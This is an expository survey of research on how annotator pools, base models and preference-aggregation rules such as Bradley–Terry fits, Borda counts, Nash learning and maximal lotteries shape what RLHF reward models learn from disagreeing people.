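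Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four of the 21 models replied to each opening message, in about 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100. Unlike OpenAI in its instructions for InstructGPT, they did not tell participants what makes an answer good.

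People largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it should fit their own values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread across the whole scale.

Which model ranked highest depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

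Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could do badly in one region because people there asked it harder questions. Women and non-binary people, for instance, raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else. But people who asked the same question still differed. Those who began one cluster of conversations by asking whether God exists included seven who were religious and seven who were not.

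### Five countries and a narrow range of answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people prefer with what models write. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. One answer was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama model. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

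The main analysis used two scales derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. If a user is struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might mention the support of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

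In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle of both scales, with a substantial share of people towards each corner. Some of that spread is chance, because each person saw only about seven prompts per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked among the three selected answers at random would typically land about 0.15 from the midpoint of a 0-to-1 scale, so a population with no real differences would also look varied.

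The models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues had 21 of them answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models had average scores on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both scales. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

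This matters for training because annotators usually compare answers sampled from such models. If all the answers are secular, a religious annotator cannot record that she wanted something else. Ordinary samples of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

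They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They took PRISM's opening prompts, had GPT-4o pick whichever answer was closer to a chosen value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the same models had before fine-tuning only about half the time, which is close to chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o made the choices in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. No people took part in this test, but any group of annotators would face the same limit, because they too can only choose among the answers they are given.

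Meta's researchers used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on each one. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, recorded under one identifier. Records like these could help developers tell a divided population from an indifferent one, the problem that Chidambaram and colleagues raised.

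### Training the same model on different people's ratings

A researcher can isolate the annotators' influence by changing only whose ratings go into training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated the toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities of five answers that a model without safety filtering had written to prompts about gender. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini.

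They also varied some of the developer's choices, such as the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement. The table gives the average score under the first option minus the average under the second.

| Options compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
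| Five-point scale or yes-or-no scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept or majority vote only | Toxicity | −0.084 |

Who supplied the ratings made a measurable difference, but how the developer handled disagreement changed toxicity more than twice as much as switching from men's ratings to women's. Keeping every rating also gave the models more training examples than a majority vote did, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because averaging the ratings produced one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all.

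The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, but GPT-4o-mini scored the models trained on these higher ratings lower on emotional awareness. It may apply a standard closer to that of the liberal and White participants. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against human experts and found 85% agreement, but the experts' scores also depend on their own standard. The experiment is good evidence that a group's judgements affect the trained model, but it doesn't establish which group's model is better.

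Members of the same group also disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a model trained on women's ratings learned from many women who disagreed with one another. Because DPO has no separate reward model, the experiment shows only indirectly how a change of annotators would affect one.

### Survey questions for reward models

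Researchers have also started with a finished model and looked for the people whose opinions it matches. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test that compares a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with those of different groups of Americans.

Critics doubt that such surveys measure anything stable in a language model. Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that models often refuse to answer or give invalid replies, and that their answers can change with the format of the question. Users also rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions about politics, so its answers to them may be weak evidence of how it would advise users.

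A reward model gives every option a score, so its output never includes a refusal. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open-source reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to percentages, using the several-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and then measured how closely those percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

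A high figure on this scale can hide disagreement. Suppose a question has four answers in order, from "very good" to "very bad". If 70% of a group say "very good" and 30% say "somewhat good", while the reward model gives 30% to "very good" and 70% to "somewhat good", 40% of the weight has to move one step to make the two distributions equal. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the match is 1 − 0.4/3, or 0.87, even though the most popular answer is different.

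How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model itself. On data from PRISM, with a different measure of distance, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the groups tended to fall in a similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with household incomes below $30,000 better than they matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

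These results are hard to reconcile with the secular, self-expressive lean that Zhang and colleagues found, although they studied chatbots' written answers rather than reward models' scores. The method may also partly explain the results. If a reward model scores all the answers about equally, its percentages will be nearly even, and it will seem to match a divided group better than a group with strong, one-sided opinions. People with extreme views would then rank low whatever the reward model had learned. Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between groups are.

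Elle tried to correct the mismatches by describing a person in the prompt. One version included a short biography, another told the model to answer as a member of the target group, and a third included a survey question about the person's background with the answer filled in. The effects were statistically detectable but small, at 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 is medium. In most cases, the reward model matched the target group better without the description.

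Elle does not establish why. One likely reason is that ordinary comparisons rarely come with a description of the annotator, so reward models do not learn to change their scores for different people. A language model might still use such a description because it was trained on so much text by and about different kinds of people. If this explanation is right, developers who want scores that depend on the user will have to train for it, as in the personal reward models that Gârbacea favours.

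The reward models differed more from one another in a separate test of stereotypes. One preferred stereotyped sentences about every type of group tested, while others showed no clear preference. Adding descriptions made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely. Elle ran these tests in 2024 on reward models that are now old, and checked the effect of question format on only one survey question.

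### "Love" and "Freedom"

If reward models trained by different teams favour the same groups, they may have learned to do so before they were trained on any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much a reward model keeps from its base model. Some of the same researchers had earlier examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored possible answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

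To see whether this was a fluke, they took ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used the models to score words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", relate to other people.

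On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the scores reflect something like approval, since differences in familiarity alone would favour the same words on both kinds of question. The differences were medium-sized, at a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

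Both families favoured communion, so they differed only in degree. The ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models. A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. The difference for care words also reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so they may have little to do with approval.

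Comparing ten existing models can't establish the cause, because they also differ in size, data and training method. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assigned to the same words. They found the same split in both the pretrained versions and the versions that Google and Meta had tuned to follow instructions, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation.

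They also applied the idea behind DPO, which treats the difference between two language models as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it, the simplest version of this reward is log q − log p. That exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

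score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A word with a probability of 40% in Llama and 10% in Gemma scores 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. A word with a probability of one in a billion in Llama and one in a trillion in Gemma has a much larger ratio between the two probabilities but scores close to zero.

"Freedom" scored highest of the more than 85,000 words and word fragments that the two vocabularies share. "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting symbol. In comparisons of other Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

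### The same comparisons on different base models

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). They trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings, and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps to see how the scores changed.

In the first experiment, they trained the two reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork dataset. The gap between the models was widest at the start. As training went on, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking.

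In the second, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More comparisons reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 to narrow it substantially. The choice of dataset made little difference. The rankings behind InstructGPT contained at least 198,000 overlapping comparisons, so a large company can collect enough, but a small team that builds on an open model may not be able to.

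More training data did not always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. When the researchers repeated the experiments with Alibaba's Qwen as the base model, the reward models leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. During training on Skywork, the Qwen-based model moved no closer to the others and may have moved further away. Even with 106,000 comparisons, the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models remained. The researchers also found a large gap between two reward models, one Gemma-based and one Llama-based, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The method might also preserve the base model's leanings, but nobody has tested this explanation.

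These experiments are the best evidence that the base model itself matters, because nothing else differed between the reward models. They don't show what in the pretraining text produced the difference. The evidence is also narrow, because Christian and colleagues trained only small reward models, on three base models, and measured the gap with single words. Their earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several words, but real answers are paragraphs long, and a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might still give the patient answer about the brother's loan the higher score. They also didn't train a language model on these rewards to see whether its advice would change.

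If the effect does extend to longer answers, base models influence the final assistant in two ways. The penalty for drift already keeps the assistant close to its starting model. The reward meant to move it away would also be biased by the base model underlying the reward model, which is often from the same family.

### What a more representative pool would change

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate letting different groups of people choose a model. They repeatedly drew a group from their American sample, picked the model that group had rated highest on average, and checked how everyone else had rated it. Groups of 100 chose better for the population than groups of 10 or 20. Groups made up only of men tended to choose worse for everyone else. By this measure, a developer with a few dozen contractors, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, would benefit from having more contractors as well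 as a wider mix of them.

Groups of 100 White participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but worse for non-White people. Representative samples may therefore do more for fairness to minorities than for average satisfaction, and a developer who looks only at the average could miss the benefit.

No choice of annotators would have produced a model that suited everyone. Even the model most popular with Americans was their top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. The participants chose among finished models, and a model trained on their ratings might have done better.

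Annotators also can't choose answers they never see. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of Indians and Brazilians, show them four secular replies to every prompt, and learn almost nothing about how many wanted a religious one. The remedy is simple, since Zhang and colleagues got much more varied answers by changing one instruction to a single model. Someone still has to decide which kinds of variety to check for, and that study's checks covered only two scales of values.

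The base model also limits the influence of a representative annotator pool. Careful recruitment is expensive, so representative datasets tend to be small, and a small dataset leaves more of the base model's leanings in place. By Zhang and colleagues' count, PRISM contains 27,172 comparisons, well below the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. Community Alignment contains more than twice the number they needed. Annotators who contradict themselves would presumably raise that number.

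Developers can detect this before training. The difference between Gemma and Llama was already visible in the probabilities they gave to single words, which anyone with access to the models can measure. A developer could compare several base models this way before paying for labels, and ask a representative group which model's leanings it would rather start from.

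## What does the standard method do with disagreement?

Even if annotators held firm preferences and saw varied answers, and the base model had no leanings left, the annotators would still disagree with one another. The developer would still need one score for each answer. Most developers just fit the Bradley–Terry formula and use whatever compromise results as the reward.

### Why the score is a Borda count

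Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this compromise amounts to a Borda count, meaning that the fitted scores rank answers by how often they beat the others on average.

If an answer wins more comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score reduces the training penalty, so training settles only when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. A higher score means a better predicted chance against every opponent, and so more predicted wins. The answer with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score, no matter whose votes produced those wins or which opponents it beat.

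The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws every pair of answers equally often, and lets the reward model give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

A Borda ranking is often what the developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if disagreement comes only from random errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the scores rank answers by average satisfaction. The ranking therefore suits Coyne's extension role, in which annotators all try to apply one standard and sometimes make mistakes, but it becomes a problem when people want different things.

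### Five people and three colours

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ask five people to rank three colours from best to worst. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's first choice and beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

The Borda count gives red 7 points (five votes against green and two against blue), blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. The Bradley–Terry fit produces the same ranking, with scores of about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue when green's is set to 0. The table compares the five people's choices with what those scores predict.

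| Pair | Actual share choosing the first colour | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

No set of scores can match all three percentages, and the best-fitting scores rank the second pair in the wrong order. Training then magnifies the mistake. If the starting model names each colour equally often and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, the trained model favours red over blue by about 21 to 1.

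If the developer removes green from the options, blue wins by three votes to two. This violates Arrow's independence condition, as the Borda count did earlier. The outcome also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. If red against blue comes up exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, red and blue get equal scores. If it comes up more often than that, blue scores higher, although nobody's preferences have changed.

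Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that a model should return blue, but red is also defensible. If everyone values a first choice at 1, a second at 0.5 and a third at 0, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6. If the three people who like blue best value red at only 0.1, red's average drops to 0.46 and blue's stays at 0.6. The rankings are identical in both cases, so they can't show which colour would please people more.

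### Students who need the grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college. The company trains the chatbot on users' comparisons of its answers. Most users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users get slightly more relevant answers, but students from poor families may not find out how they could afford college.

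The researchers call the user's income hidden context, meaning something that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Hidden context can also be the day of the week, or whether an annotator reads "helpful" as informative or comforting. They prove that with hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they don't conclude that intense preferences should always win.

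Their remedy, distributional preference learning, is to detect the disagreement before deciding what to do about it. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which one version describes with an average and a spread. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a random draw from A's range is higher than one from B's. The spread should be small for an answer that everybody finds mediocre and large for one that half the annotators love and half hate.

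The researchers tested this by mixing Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harm comparisons without labeling them for the reward model. Differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it was trained only on the harm comparisons, and 53% when it was trained on the mixture. The method therefore did detect that the mixture lacked information.

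They then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The distributional model in this table assigns a probability to each of several possible scores.

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
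| Ordinary, harm data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mixed data, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, mixed data, using a pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An answer's pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of its score distribution. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and one answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their pessimistic scores are about −0.3 and 0.3, so the less divisive answer ranks higher despite its lower mean.

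The whole improvement came from this pessimism, since the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used its average. They tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on the scores. Also, the conflict in their data was between two tasks, which is probably easier to detect than a conflict between people who read the same instructions but have different values. Pessimism makes sense for dangerous answers, but for matters of taste it would let a small minority block almost anything, which is an extreme form of the protection MaxMin-RLHF gives the worst-off group.

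### When a faint preference counts as much as a strong one

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction developers lose by training on comparisons. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by her own Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who values A at u_A and B at u_B picks A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s(u_A − u_B)))

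The number s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the β in the drift penalty.) Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 88% of the time if s is 2, and almost always if s is 10.

Suppose 80% of users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average value, at 0.60 compared with 0.48 for A.

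| Sharpness | Majority picks A | Minority picks A | Overall share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 55% | 12% | 46% |
| s = 10 | 73% | almost never | 58% |
| Perfectly consistent choices | 100% | never | 80% |

When people's choices are noisy, RLHF favours B, the better answer. The majority barely cares, so its votes are nearly random and mostly cancel out, while the minority votes reliably for B. When choices are less noisy, the majority's slight preference counts for more and A wins. Noise in the labels can therefore carry information about how much people care. If a developer asked each person the same question many times and recorded only their most frequent answer, A's share of the votes would rise towards 80%, and the cleaner data would produce a worse model.

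### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which compares answers in pairs instead of ranking them by a single score. The developer estimates how often people prefer one answer to another, for any two answers, and then treats training as a game between two language models. Each model produces an answer, and its payoff is how often people prefer that answer to the other model's. The developer looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

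Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn studied in the 1980s. A lottery here is a set of probabilities, one for each option. It is maximal if no other lottery would beat it on average, with each contest between two options weighted by its margin of votes. If a Condorcet winner exists, meaning an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the colours example, it picks blue.

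When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery spreads probability over the options in it. The 23 annotators in the earlier table preferred confronting the brother to waiting by 1 vote, waiting to forgiving by 3, and forgiving to confronting by 7. The lottery selects each option with probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 7/11 for waiting, 3/11 for confronting and 1/11 for forgiving. Waiting has the highest probability because its only defeat is by a single vote.

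Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the two approaches on Gemma 2, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated people. With the preferences of the five people above, RLHF produced a model that almost always said red, and a method related to Nash learning produced one that almost always said blue. When green was not an option, both models said blue. When the simulated preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other model named each colour about a third of the time.

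These experiments confirm that the theorems describe what training does in a simple case. They don't show what happens with long answers, thousands of different prompts and a substantial drift penalty.

Nash learning also doesn't recover how strongly people feel. With only two answers, it picks whichever wins more than half of the comparisons, so at a sharpness of 10 it would also choose A, against the wishes of the 20% who care most. It protects the majority's preference, so it helps a minority only when both groups want the same answer.

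### How bad can the average get?

Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by their distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average. In the two-answer example, a method that picks A when B is better achieves 0.48 where 0.60 was possible, a ratio of 1.25. The ratio is much higher in the worst case.

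Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are many possible answers and s is 10. About 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance exactly, so every pair of answers splits the vote 50 to 50. The special answer's average value to users is five times that of any other, but a developer who gets one comparison from each user cannot identify it.

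In general, when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

This is about 1.3 when s is 2 and 5 when s is 10. If people supply several comparisons each, a method that kept each person's choices together might do better, but standard RLHF and Nash learning pool everyone's choices. The table gives approximate bounds for large s and unlimited data.

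| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least s/2 | At least s/2 |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF, including DPO | Between s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee in both columns. RLHF does worse in the first column and far worse in the second. (Gölz and colleagues analyse a fixed limit on drift, and prove that it is equivalent to the usual penalty.)

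An example shows how the drift limit causes the damage. Suppose s is 10 and there are three answers: a popular one, a tolerable one and a niche one. Nearly everyone values the popular answer at 1, the tolerable one at 0.1 and the niche one at 0. One user in 5,000 values the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. Almost every comparison in the data is between the popular answer and one of the other two. The popular answer usually wins, but the niche answer beats it slightly more often than the tolerable one does, because of the few users who value it, so the niche answer gets a higher score than the tolerable one.

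Without a drift limit, this wouldn't matter, because the model would learn to give the popular answer. But suppose the starting model almost never gives that answer, and the limit prevents it from learning to. That leaves the other two answers, and RLHF pushes the model towards the niche one. Average satisfaction is then 0.0002, whereas the tolerable answer would have given 0.1. Nash learning avoids this by comparing a policy only with rivals that the limit also allows.

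The example requires the popular answer to appear tens of thousands of times as often as the others in the data, and it requires annotators to compare answers that the starting model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare the starting model's own answers. This result is therefore less of a concern for a developer who has annotators judge the model's own answers than for one who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers. If the choice of one answer in a pair affects the choice of the other, the worst case for RLHF has no upper limit, even for a fixed s.

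### Guarantees for groups

Low distortion for the whole population can still leave some members with a bad result. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to a list of groups that the developer chooses in advance. The groups can overlap, so one user might be a parent, a woman and a remote worker. Training a separate model for every combination would leave too little data for each, since 20 groups can form about a million combinations.

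Their algorithm keeps one policy for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the policies of the groups she belongs to, records one comparison from her, and uses it to update all of those policies. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the drift limit allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

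Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, divided into six overlapping groups. They used the ratings to simulate the comparisons people would have made and to measure how satisfied each group would be. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

| Policy | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 |
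| Serving a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning has the best guarantee for average satisfaction, but that guarantee does not protect the worst-off group. Compared with serving coffee at random, Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups.

The simulated people in this test chose with perfect consistency, a case in which the theory sets no upper limit on distortion, but the worst-off group lost between about 7% and 22% of the satisfaction it could have had. The main comparison did not include standard RLHF, and coffee is a favourable subject for group-based training because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. The method also needs to know each user's groups during and after training, which is a demanding requirement if the groups are religious or political.

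### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A higher. But this carries over to RLHF only if the reward model can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. A typical reward model works this way if the developer trains only its last layer.

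The Bradley–Terry fit can provably fail two tests, unanimity and majority consistency, even when the developer has everyone's complete rankings. Majority consistency requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a weighted sum can produce it. A broad family of similar methods can also fail both tests.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* how fitting a reward model can reverse a preference that nobody disputes. Suppose an annotator cares ten times as much about warmth as about detail. Answer A has one more unit of detail than answer B and is equally warm. Answer C is 0.01 units warmer than B and 0.01 units less detailed. She prefers C to B because the gain in warmth matters more to her than the loss of detail. Now suppose the reward model's weights are limited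 in size. The biggest difference among the three answers is A's extra detail, so the fit reduces its penalty most by putting nearly all the weight on detail. The model then scores B above C, reversing her preference.

In practice, disagreement between annotators can limit the size of the model's weights. A large weight produces confident predictions, which incur a large training loss when some annotators choose the other answer. Fitting the disputed answers can therefore use up the model's limited weights and leave too little to represent a preference that all the annotators share.

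A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, within suitable limits on the weights. They conjecture that the result extends to the transformers that developers use. But their counterexamples require carefully positioned answers, and more of them as the reward model grows. The proofs don't establish how often a large reward model would rank an answer above one that everyone prefers.

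Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Replace each pair's votes with the majority's verdict before fitting. Ge and colleagues show that this secures majority consistency, but that no method of this kind can guarantee unanimity, because a 51% majority and a unanimous one look the same to it.
- Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority. Put first the answer with the highest count that a weighted sum can rank first without reversing a unanimous preference, then fill second place in the same way, and so on. Ge and colleagues prove that this meets both requirements.
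- Change the data and keep the usual training. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every possible direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. Majority consistency can still fail.

None of these is ready for use. Ge and colleagues say their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. Perfectly even comparisons are also an idealisation, although a developer could rescale differences to the same length and collect more comparisons of neglected kinds.

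Hundreds of annotators seldom all agree, so unanimity matters most when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply it to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, a reward that ranks the first answer lower is hard to defend.

Majority consistency is easier to dispute. If 51% of voters want one thing and 49% another, the requirement gives the 51% everything, and a shift of two voters in a hundred reverses the result. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that a compromise may often be better. They also cite a 2025 proposal by Kim and colleagues for population-proportional alignment, in which a group's influence on the policy matches its share of the population. That would give the 49% nearly half the influence. But as the earlier example of direct and cautious answers showed, a random mixture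 can satisfy fewer people than always siding with the majority.

### Cycles, and pairs with a single label

When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can represent them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The reward model's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

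They also point out that a reward model can only detect a cycle among answers it can tell apart. A crude model that treats A and C as the same answer misses both the cycle and a real difference between the two answers. A more detailed model represents that difference but then can't fit all the preferences. A richer representation of answers can therefore reduce one kind of error while exposing another.

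According to Dong and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Liu and others (a different team from the one that wrote the statistical survey) proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This can't hold in every setting, because with three answers and every ranking equally likely, a classic calculation puts the chance of a cycle at about 9%, even with very many annotators. The result must depend on further assumptions about the answers or about how preferences vary. A cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if everyone agrees on a better answer.

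Another 2025 paper, by Xiao and others, defends RLHF. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, if a single annotator labels each pair, RLHF respects majorities and picks the Condorcet winner. This result and the example of the colours are about different majorities, so they don't contradict each other.

When a pair has one label, the "majority" on that pair is one person. Suppose the developer asks one randomly chosen member of the group of five about each pair of colours. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the other two with a probability of 60%. Blue therefore wins both of its contests 36% of the time, red wins both of its contests 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. A colour that wins both contests gets the highest score, so RLHF's ranking matches the majority in the recorded labels. But blue, the colour that most of the five people prefer,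 comes first only 36% of the time.

The defence also weakens when prompts resemble one another. If a thousand users ask nearly the same question, and a different annotator labels each pair, the reward model learns from all the labels together. In those labels, blue beats red about 60% of the time and red beats green every time, which are the percentages that put red first. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, one simulated person supplied each label, but the same three pairs came up hundreds of times, and RLHF chose red.

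Single labels are common in real datasets, so the result of Xiao and others probably holds for many individual prompts. But we can learn little from it about whether a trained model follows the majority of the people it serves, because one label per pair doesn't show what that majority wants.

### How often would another rule choose differently?

These theorems all show only what can happen. To decide whether to replace the standard method, a developer would also need to know how often the Borda count, majority rule and Nash learning favour different answers on real prompts.

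The rules always agree when there are only two answers. With three or more, they still agree if people's pooled choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the highest-scoring answer then wins a majority against every other answer. They can differ only when the formula fits badly, so measuring the fit is a good place to start.

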